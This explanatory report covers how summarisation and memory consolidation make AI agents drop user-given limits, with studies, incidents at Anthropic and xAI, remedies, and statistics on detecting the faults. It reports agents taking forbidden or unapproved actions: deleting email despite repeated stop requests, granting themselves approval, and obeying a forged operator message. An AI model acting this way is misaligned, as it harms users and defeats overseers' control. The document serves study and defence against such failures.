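Salle and colleagues suggest that a model leaves rules out because it writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. They did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the fact that the goal and the progress leave traces in many places, such as the agent's recent steps and the files it has written. A limit may leave none, because obeying it often means not doing something. If the owner mentions legal holds once at the start and no held message turns up, the next 100,000 tokens may not refer to holds at all.

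A rule's position in the session greatly affects whether it survives summarisation. In one set of Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept 36 per cent of the rules from users' first message, 57 per cent from the middle of the session and 80 per cent from the last message before compaction. Repeating a rule also helped, with most of the improvement coming from the first ten repetitions.

The summariser also has to predict what the agent will need later. Chen, Pan and colleagues traced failures of coding and web-browsing agents to their summaries. About 90 per cent of these failures came from omissions, and in most of the others the summary had changed or invented something. One agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. Its summary left out this restriction and said to remove the function everywhere, so the agent did, and the code broke.

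### The inbox incident and its reconstruction

Summer Yue believes that compaction caused her agent to start deleting her email. In the posts that Willison reproduced on 23 February 2026, she wrote that the arrangement had been working well on a small "toy inbox", but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it three times in the next three minutes to stop. The agent kept running commands. It had labelled one of them a "nuclear option", which would trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

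Her explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without the summary, which the posts don't include. It also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages when the deletions were already under way. The messages may not have reached the model until it had finished its current run of commands, but that is a guess.

Wang and colleagues designed their inbox experiment to reconstruct this incident. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and set compaction to start at 100,000 tokens. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the harness used OpenClaw's wording for the summary. That wording includes a heading under which the model should list any constraints and preferences the user has mentioned. Three quarters of the summaries still left out the instruction to wait.

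The results given earlier, with unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions and in 13 when the user restated the instruction, are based on only 20 runs of the first part of the task. The researchers continued from each of the 20 summaries with five different wordings of "keep going". No agent deleted an email before compaction, but that result comes from 20 runs, not 100. The instruction survived in 5 of the 20 summaries.

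### How often summaries keep a user's limits

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as a ban on sending messages on the user's behalf. They inserted each one into 150 long histories (50 each of chats, tasks with tools, and online research). On average, only 17 per cent of the constraints remained after compaction.

That average covers eight ways of compacting, two of which don't produce a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual tokens that a small model rates as unimportant. Both lost practically everything. The other six, in which a language model wrote a summary, kept about 23 per cent.

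With OpenClaw's wording, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of the constraints in research histories but only 7 per cent in chats. The chats may have been unrealistically hard, because each 100,000-token history joined about 128 separate conversations. But even the best method kept only 29 per cent of 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues.

GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint had survived. Its judgements matched a human checker's on all 50 summaries that both assessed, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the low figures. A bigger limitation is that most of the summarisers were fairly small models, and larger ones might do better.

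Wang and colleagues also checked what agents did, using six of the constraints and a simulated set of tools:

| What the agent had in its context | Behaviour that met the constraint |
|---|---:|
| Full history, without the constraint | 28% |
| Full history, with the constraint | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 32% |
| Summary, with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the agents behaved almost as if the user had never stated the constraint. The table also shows that agents can follow a rule less reliably when the history is very long, even if the rule is still in it.

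Summaries kept many more of the constraints when the history was shorter. At 10,000 tokens, summaries of tasks with tools kept up to about 90 per cent. A harness could therefore compact earlier, but it would then have to compact more often, and each new summary could lose another rule. Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions, so they don't know whether compacting earlier would preserve more rules over a whole session.

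### What agents do once a rule has gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) looked more closely at the link between a missing rule and a forbidden action. (This Chen is not the first author of *Slipstream*.) Each of nine scenarios begins with a rule, continues with harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. In one, a company forbids email to outside addresses, and a user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program, not a model, checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address.

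Seven models ran each scenario three times under each condition. With the full history, none broke a rule. After compaction, they broke one in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the violation rate was 47 per cent, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

Chen then used a model to sort summaries from five of the agents by whether they still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it, and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it did not. Some of these runs tested deliberately induced loss, in which material that the agent reads makes its summary more likely to omit the rule. A majority vote of three judging models on 81 runs gave almost the same result, 0 and 40 per cent, although one of the three was useless because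 it marked every rule as missing.

Chen tested whether losing a rule from a summary causes the agent to break it, or whether the loss is only a sign of a poor summary and the agent goes wrong for some other reason. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when Chen removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen restored it and left the rest of the summary unchanged. The agent also never broke the rule when given an unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone was not the cause, at least at that length.

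Chen had three models write summaries for one another to separate the summariser's influence from the agent's. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 runs of each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but broke the rule in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's. The summariser had a larger effect than the agent, with average violation rates ranging from 9 to 60 per cent depending on which summariser was used. But averaged over all three kinds of summary, DeepSeek broke the rule in 55 per cent of runs and Claude in 29 per cent, so Chen goes slightly too far in concluding that the summariser is responsible and the agent is not.

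The kind of rule mattered even more. Five of the nine rules were specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, and compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four were general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of those rose by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse requests that break these general norms, and compaction doesn't change their weights. But a model can learn of a particular company's $100 purchase limit only from its context.

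Several features of the study probably raise the 30 per cent figure. Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summary, and varying this limit had a strong effect. With a limit of 300 words, 88 per cent of the rules survived and agents broke 7 per cent of them. With a limit of 15 words, 23 per cent survived and agents broke 28 per cent. The tools were simulated, and the agent had to finish with a single tool call, so it had little opportunity to ask the user first. Every scenario also contained a request that broke the rule, whereas in ordinary use such a request might never come.

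Chen also tested the same rules in different places. Compaction didn't increase violations of rules in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, because harnesses usually don't compact that message. Violations rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output. A company that builds its own agent can put rules in the system message, but a user who gives an instruction partway through a task usually can't.

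The problem also occurs outside Chen's own harness. With the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 per cent of 20 runs and GLM in 70 per cent. These tests used few runs and still had simulated tools, but LangMem's actual code removed the rule.

### Rules lost during long coding tasks

Salle and colleagues studied agents that worked for hours on realistic tasks. In ProgramBench, one of their three benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Under the rules in the first message, the agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The researchers explicitly asked for the summary to include constraints that should persist.

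On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each rule was present in the summaries. When one of the researchers checked 110 of them, most disagreements were over rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had counted as present and the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

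Task scores barely changed, so a tester who watched only the scores would have seen nothing wrong. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about twice per run at a threshold of 380,000 tokens and about 15 times at 160,000, yet it scored about the same. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were similarly steady. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold. Salle and colleagues think scores held up because an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own files, which contain the work but not the rules.

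Real coding sessions gave a milder picture. From 44 sessions between users and an agent, the researchers extracted 269 constraints that were in force just before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them, though a second judging model put this at about 75 per cent. The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---:|
| Feature requirement (what to build) | 6.2% |
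| Process instruction (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion (what not to change) | 36.8% |

The overall figure is much higher than the 17 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features to build, which are part of the goal rather than limits on it. The sessions also used different models, and some users may have repeated their instructions.

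It is less certain that these losses changed what the agents did. In the ProgramBench runs where the agent had not already cheated, it broke a rule after 23 of the 3,940 cases in which a summary had dropped that rule (0.6 per cent) and after 3 of the 1,040 in which the summary had kept it (0.3 per cent). Chance could easily produce this gap. In the coding sessions, agents violated dropped constraints in 7 of the 24 cases where those constraints became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 for constraints that the summary had kept. That difference could also be due to chance.

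Compaction can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations. In 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

These results are compatible with Chen's. In Chen's scenarios, a request to break the rule always followed its loss. An agent rebuilding a program may never have a reason to go online, and half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions never became relevant again. The studies suggest that summaries often lose rules, and that an agent that has lost a rule is much more likely to break it if someone then asks it to. They don't show how often such a request follows a lost rule in ordinary use.

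### Claims that lose their restrictions in memory

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. A model picks out facts and preferences from the history and stores them as short statements, a process developers call memory consolidation.

Suppose a supplier writes to the owner of the mail archive and claims that the legal hold on a contract has ended. The agent reads the message and stores the note "The hold on the contract has ended." The note omits that the claim came from a supplier, who has no authority to lift a hold. A month later, the agent deletes the emails about the contract. The rule about legal holds is still intact, but the agent applied it to a claim it should not have relied on.

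Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "authority collapse" in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. They had seven models write notes from these histories, using seven sets of instructions based largely on existing memory systems.

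In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note carried too much authority. The exception avoided this only because it stored no claims from unauthorised sources, not because its design was safer. A single note with too much authority was enough for a combination to be counted, so the rate matters more than the count. On average, 17.8 per cent of the unauthorised claims became notes without their restrictions. The models stored only 26 per cent of these claims, so about two thirds of the stored claims had lost their restrictions.

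When the researchers gave agents notes that lacked the source, the agents took the unauthorised action 50.3 per cent of the time. In a more realistic test, where the system wrote and retrieved its own notes, the rate was 16.9 per cent.

It fell to zero when the system labelled each note with what it could authorise. A model identified the message that supported the note, and a fixed rule set the label according to the source of that message. The system completed about 40 per cent of permitted tasks with or without labels, so the improvement did not come from refusing more often. However, the low completion rate means the test involved a system that often failed to act on what users had told it.

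Errors from compaction could also pass into memory. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if a harness extracts its notes from a summary, a mistake in the summary is stored as fact. They know of no benchmark that tests such chains end to end.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking for a better summary is the simplest remedy, but it has had limited success. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's summarisation prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses. In the chat histories, this raised the share of constraints that survived from 1 to 25 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent with Qwen3.

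A harness can instead leave some of the text unsummarised. Chen compared four ways of compacting, and the only one without violations kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule. With the other three, agents broke the rule in 26 to 38 per cent of runs. Keeping the first turn uses only the space that turn takes up, but it does not protect rules given later. It might not have helped Yue, whose request began "Check this inbox too", which suggests it was not her first.

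Another option is to replace old tool output with placeholders and keep the instructions word for word. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment on shorter coding tasks in which this worked as well as summarising and cost less. A very long session would still fill the context window eventually.

**A separate extractor** can decide which constraints to keep, instead of the summariser. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a register. After every compaction, the harness appends the register to the summary. The register held 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints in all three kinds of history, and agents complied with 93 to 96 per cent of them in multiple-choice tests. For 100,000 tokens of history, the extra reading took from 0.03 seconds, with only one user message, to 13 seconds, for a long chat.

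The extractor was weakest on limits on what an agent may do, the kind of rule that Yue's agent broke. It caught 88 per cent of these on average and 83 per cent in chats. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent had loaded from a file.

**Constraint pinning**, Chen's remedy, keeps the rules in a protected part of memory that compaction cannot alter, and the harness reinserts them word for word after every summary. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens each time. Agents completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in the ordinary history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

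Pinning works only for a rule that the harness can recognise and quote. A user who always asks to see drafts before the agent sends them may expect the agent to keep showing them, without ever having stated a rule. The harness also has to remove a pinned rule when its owner withdraws it, which creates a new weakness if the harness accepts withdrawals as ordinary text. When a message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, agents broke those rules in 17 per cent of runs. Attaching a warning to the rules reduced this only to 10 per cent. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel that text in the context cannot imitate.

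Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting the rules into a list before the agent reads any outside material, so that the material can't influence the list. After each compaction, a model would check whether the summary still contains every rule on the list, and ordinary software would block or repair a summary that failed. The check requires at least one more model call per compaction, and the checking model can make mistakes too.

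In *Slipstream*, the agent keeps working from the full history while another model writes the summary, and a third model then compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime. This raised accuracy on coding and browsing tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points, and cut total time by up to 40 per cent because the agent did not have to wait. But the comparison covers only two to four steps on average, so it would catch a missing fact that the agent was about to use but could easily miss the legal-hold clause if no held message came up in those steps.

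None of these methods ensures that an agent will obey a rule that is in its context. In one of the 13 inbox sessions that still went wrong after the user restated the instruction, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails. A check outside the model, like the Cedar policy on refunds, could have blocked those deletions whatever the summary contained.

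## Why partial corruption passes ordinary tests

An ordinary test gives a controller some sample tasks, checks that its outputs are in the right form, and averages the scores. An archive agent that has lost its hold clause can do well on such a test because the clause rarely matters, the agent's output still looks normal, the average hides a small local change, and the test may never put the agent in the state where the fault appears.

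### Rare cases

Without the hold clause, the agent makes a wrong decision about 5 of the 1,000 messages in the archive. A tester who picks a message at random therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance of picking one of them. The chance that 20 independent tests find the fault is only about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰).

In general, if a fraction *p* of cases reveals a fault, *n* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault, that probability must be no more than 0.05:

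> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative, reverses the inequality, so the number of tests needed is

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For the hold clause this comes to 598. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*, which gives 600 here.

| Damage to the archive rule | Messages that reveal it | Chance that 20 tests find it | Tests needed for 95% |
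|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approval clause missing | 315 | over 99.9% | 8 |
| "Not" missing from the hold clause | 50 | 64% | 59 |
| Whole rule missing | 45 | 60% | 66 |
| Hold clause missing | 5 | 9.5% | 598 |

The formula allows the tester to pick the same message twice. Without repeats, 450 tests would be enough for this archive, but that is still almost half of its messages.

After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.3 per cent after 1,000 clean tests and 14 per cent after 20 (calculated exactly, because the approximation is less accurate for small samples).

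These figures assume that the agent fails every time a revealing case comes up. In Chen's experiments with summaries, agents asked to break a lost rule did so in only 38 per cent of runs. If the archive agent deleted held messages at that rate, *p* would fall to 0.0019 and the tester would need about 1,580 tests.

### Normal-looking output

Automatic checks often test form, such as whether the program ran without crashing, whether a command is valid and whether the message it refers to exists. But a command to delete a message under legal hold has the same form as a command to delete any other message. To recognize the deletion as an error, the tester needs an independent source of correct answers, such as the legal department's list of holds. If the tester derives the expected answers from the damaged rule, the agent's answers will match them every time.

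An agent may also correct its own mistakes before it finishes a task, and a test that scores only the result doesn't measure the extra work. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company's evaluations missed a series of faults partly because its model, Claude, often recovers well from isolated errors.

People who work alongside an agent can notice when it starts to behave oddly, but nobody is watching an automated job. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who found that a drop in quality went unnoticed in an automated pipeline "until 3 tasks downstream". By then the original mistake may be hard to trace.

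### Averages

Suppose the agent normally handles 970 of a tester's 1,000 messages correctly. Losing the hold clause causes at most five more errors, so the score falls from 97 per cent to no lower than 96.5 per cent. A fresh sample of 1,000 messages would typically shift the score by about half a point even if the clause were intact, so the drop would be weak evidence of a fault.

Testing both versions on the same messages is more sensitive, because the tester can see which answers changed. But *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which proposes statistical tests for this purpose, shows that a drop of a given size is harder to detect when more answers flip between right and wrong.

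Suppose a model gets 10 fewer questions right on a 1,000-question test than it did before. If only 10 answers changed, all for the worse, chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 1,000 times. If 100 answers changed, 55 for the worse and 45 for the better, chance would produce a net loss at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even an undamaged model may change many answers from one run to the next.

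Benchmarks usually also average over several tasks. If the score on one task out of 20 falls by 10 points, the overall score falls by half a point. *When LLMs get significantly worse* compares a pooled test, which combines the answers from all tasks, with a "max drop" test, which checks whether the most significant fall in any one task is too large to be chance. The pooled test works best when the damage affects many tasks, and the max drop test when it affects only one, as a lost clause often would. The paper recommends raising an alarm if either of these or a third, intermediate test finds a significant drop. Using all three covers more kinds of damage but produces more false alarms than any one test alone.

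These methods help only if the benchmark includes a task on which the clause makes a difference. The lack of such tasks is probably why scores barely changed in Salle and colleagues' coding experiments while summaries dropped the rules, and it is a reason to write tests for each clause.

### States that tests never reach

The sampling formula applies only if the test cases resemble real use. If a fault appears only in a state that the tests never reach, *p* is zero in testing, whatever its value in real use, and running more of those tests will not find the fault. Summer Yue's toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more trials on it would not have revealed what compaction would do to her instruction.

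The state that exposes the corruption may be unrelated to the task, such as the length of a session, the time since the user's last message, the server that answers, or the number of requests the server is processing. Short, fresh sessions under fixed conditions cover few of these states, but testers reasonably prefer them because they use few resources and are easy to repeat.

### Faults that reached users

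Anthropic and xAI have published unusually detailed accounts of faults that got past their tests. The table gives the time from each change to its first fix or withdrawal, because the companies do not always say when they found the cause.

| Fault | Time until fixed | Corrupted a stored rule? |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | 30 days | No |
| Wrong candidates for Claude's next word, 2025 | 10 to 18 days | No |
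| Claude Code's earlier reasoning erased, 2026 | 15 days | No, but it damaged the context |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers, 2025 | 8 days | No |
| Limit on the length of Claude Code's text, 2026 | 4 days | No, Anthropic had approved it |
| Old instructions restored to Grok's prompt, July 2025 | 16 hours | Yes |
| Unauthorised instruction in Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Less than a day | Yes |

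**The 2025 Claude faults** were in the software that serves the model to users. On 5 August some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 per cent, began going to servers configured for a longer context window. A tester would have needed 373 random requests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting one that was affected, and might not have recognised a slightly worse answer as a fault.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers made the fault worse, and at its peak two days later the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. About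 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Another fault affected how the software chose the next word. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates. On Google's TPU processors, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault disappear.

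A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Anthropic's engineers had added it because the most probable word sometimes disappeared from the candidates. They later traced that problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations, fixed it and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper fault in the approximate method.

The fault that inserted stray characters was easier to see because it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, but a reply that breaks a rule the controller has lost would normally pass it.

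None of these faults changed a rule, so they are evidence only about detection. They are still useful because Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked outputs by hand, and released changes to small groups first. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

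**The 2026 Claude Code faults** came from changes to the agent harness. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so the model can see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then, the stored copy that made repeated requests cheaper would have expired, so clearing the reasoning would reduce the cost of resuming.

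A bug made the harness clear the reasoning at every later turn and keep only the most recent block. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic staff.

These checks missed the bug partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Reviewers had trouble finding the bug because it depended on how the harness, the model's interface and the reasoning feature worked together. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

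A state that tests rarely cover can be common in use. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time in them than in recent ones.

The bug removed the model's reasoning but not the user's instructions, so it did not delete a rule. It could still have had a similar effect in some sessions. If the model had inferred from the code that it must not change a certain file and recorded this only in its reasoning, the bug could have removed that conclusion.

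The other fault was a new line in Claude Code's standing instructions, or system prompt. It told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

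A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model's true accuracy fell from 70 to 67 per cent, a tester who gave each version a separate sample of questions would need nearly 3,800 questions per version to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Even a sample that large would have missed the drop unless it included tasks on which shorter text lowered performance. Anthropic had approved the line, so this was a specification fault rather than corruption.

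After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those evaluations would not necessarily have exposed either of the 2026 faults, which affected the harness and left the underlying service intact.

An update to Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, corrupted its stored instructions in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the update restored a set of obsolete instructions, including ones that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

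Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Its engineers found the harmful lines by removing parts of the text and checking the effect, much as Anthropic later did. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that, according to the company, the lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread instead of responding responsibly or refusing.

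Going by xAI's account, this is the clearest case of partial corruption in the table. Nobody intended to restore the instructions, the rest of the system kept working, and a limit on what Grok would write no longer applied in some conversations. The fault added text instead of deleting a clause, but had a similar result. The explanation comes from the company itself, though, and Musk described the problem at the time as a bot that was "too compliant to user prompts".

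According to the statement reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody at xAI made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 am on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. The replies were coherent, so they would have passed a check of their language. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says the episode lasted a few hours.

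Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about South Africa. She told Newsday (2025) that somebody had probably hard-coded the response and by mistake made it appear far more often than intended. If she is right, people noticed the change quickly because no working condition limited when the response appeared. The same instruction might have lasted much longer if it had applied only to questions about South Africa.

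Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found an earlier change to Grok's prompt, an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They found it by reading the prompt, which xAI had left open to them. An answer that leaves out certain sources need not look strange, so tests of the output could easily have missed the change.

Part of the difference in detection times comes from who could see the output. Grok posts its replies in public, where one strange answer can reach thousands of people. Most of Claude's conversations are private, so each user sees only their own. Users might therefore not quickly notice a lost restriction in a private agent, even though the Grok faults were short-lived.

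### Comparing behaviour with a past baseline

An operator can also monitor a system in use by comparing its current behaviour with its behaviour in an earlier period. Useful measures include the length of outputs, the number of refusals, and how often an agent asks for approval. This works best when the damage causes a large change in one of the measures.

Suppose the archive agent reviews 1,000 new messages a day, in the same mix as before, and normally deletes an average of 45. The operator sets an alarm for any day with 65 or more deletions. If each message is independent of the others, chance alone triggers it about once every 14 months. If the approval clause disappears, deletions jump to about 360 a day, and the alarm goes off on the first day.

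Losing the hold clause raises average daily deletions only from 45 to 50. The alarm then goes off on about one day in 48, so the agent will have deleted about 240 held messages, on average, by the first alarm. A 30-day average would show the change clearly, but only after about 150 wrongful deletions and if the mix of mail stayed the same. An annual clear-out could easily change the average more than losing the clause does.

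A measure tied to the clause works much better. Suppose the agent also logs each old, approved message it keeps because of a hold, normally about five a day. If the clause disappears, the count falls to zero immediately. With the clause intact, a zero day would happen by chance about twice a year, but two in a row only about once in 60 years. However, this works only if somebody thought of the right measure before the clause was lost.

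Adding measures makes this more likely but also increases false alarms. With 50 independent measures, each as reliable as the alarm on deletions, the operator would get a false alarm about every eight days. Engineers may then ignore the alarms, or raise the thresholds and miss smaller faults.

Outsiders can make such comparisons from their own records. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing sooner. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but her approach has an advantage over a benchmark because it can detect a change in how an agent works even when the agent still completes its tasks.

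User complaints are a less stable baseline, even though they helped Anthropic find its faults. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because people had come to expect more. A company would therefore investigate many healthy models if it treated every rise in complaints as a fault, but it could overlook a real fault by blaming rising expectations.

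Overlapping changes also make it harder to identify the cause of a problem. Anthropic introduced its limit on text length on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed a difference could easily have attributed it to the new model. Because the limit also affected Opus 4.6, which had not changed, comparing that model's results before and after the release would have helped to separate the two causes. Comparing idle sessions with active ones could have revealed the reasoning bug. But each split of the data leaves fewer cases in each group and adds another comparison that can give a false alarm.

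A gradual release avoids some of these problems. If only half of the users receive a change, both groups still face the same news, seasonal work and rise in expectations, so the operator can compare the two groups instead of relying on the past as a baseline. Anthropic now plans gradual releases, longer trial periods and broader evaluations for changes that might reduce quality, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. These measures cover changes that somebody chooses to release. A bit flip or a clause lost from a summary has no release date, and the operator has no unaffected group to compare with unless it has kept one.

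## Integrity checks: checksums, error-correcting codes and signatures

A tester needs about 600 random messages for a good chance of noticing that the archive agent has lost its hold clause. An integrity check can find the same loss in one comparison because it examines the stored rule rather than the agent's behaviour. The method is much the same for every kind of store. When somebody saves or approves the data, a program or circuit calculates a short check value from it, then later recalculates the value and compares the two. If they differ, either the data or the saved check value has changed.

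### Parity and cyclic redundancy checks

The simplest check value is a parity bit, which makes the total number of 1s even. The motor's limit of 100 degrees is 01100100 in binary. That has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If the first digit flips and raises the limit to 228, the total becomes five, and the circuit reports an error the next time it reads the limit. If a second bit flips, the total is even again and the damage goes undetected. Parity detects only an odd number of flips, so it misses heavy random damage about half the time. It also can't show which bit is wrong.

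A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. The division subtracts without borrowing, so two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. To protect the data 1101 with the divisor 1011, a program first adds three zeros to make room for the remainder. It then lines the divisor up with the leading 1 and subtracts, again and again:

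> 1101000 → 110000 → 11100 → 1010 → 1

The remainder is 001 in three bits, so the program stores 1101001. Whoever reads the data later divides this number by 1011, and a nonzero remainder means the data is damaged.

Programs usually make this comparison when a file arrives or they load a table of parameters. A well-chosen 32-bit CRC catches every single-bit flip and every burst of damage up to 32 bits long. Longer random damage has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, because only one of the 2³² possible remainders is correct. If a network corrupted one file every second, a bad file would pass the check about once every 136 years.

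These odds apply only to damage after the program calculates the check value. If an operator writes a wrong number through the normal process, the system calculates a new check value to match it. The upload that disabled Mars Global Surveyor's array limits was an ordinary write to the wrong addresses, so check bits in the spacecraft's memory would presumably have matched the bad data. A CRC of the approved parameter table, kept on Earth, would have differed from one calculated on the spacecraft after the upload.

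### Error-correcting memory

A Hamming code, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, uses overlapping parity checks to work out which bit has flipped. Suppose a controller stores four switches as 1011, where 1 means that a limit is on. The code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and puts check bits in the other three:

| Check bit | Positions whose total it makes even | Data bits among them | Value |
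|---|---|---|---:|
| Position 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Position 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The full word is 0110011. If the bit at position 6 flips, the third limit turns off and the word becomes 0110001. The check at position 1 still passes, but the checks at positions 2 and 4 fail. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, so the circuit flips the bit at position 6 back.

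This code cannot correct two flips. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, the checks at 2 and 4 fail again, and the circuit mistakenly flips position 6, which was right. The switches now read 0101, and three of the four are wrong.

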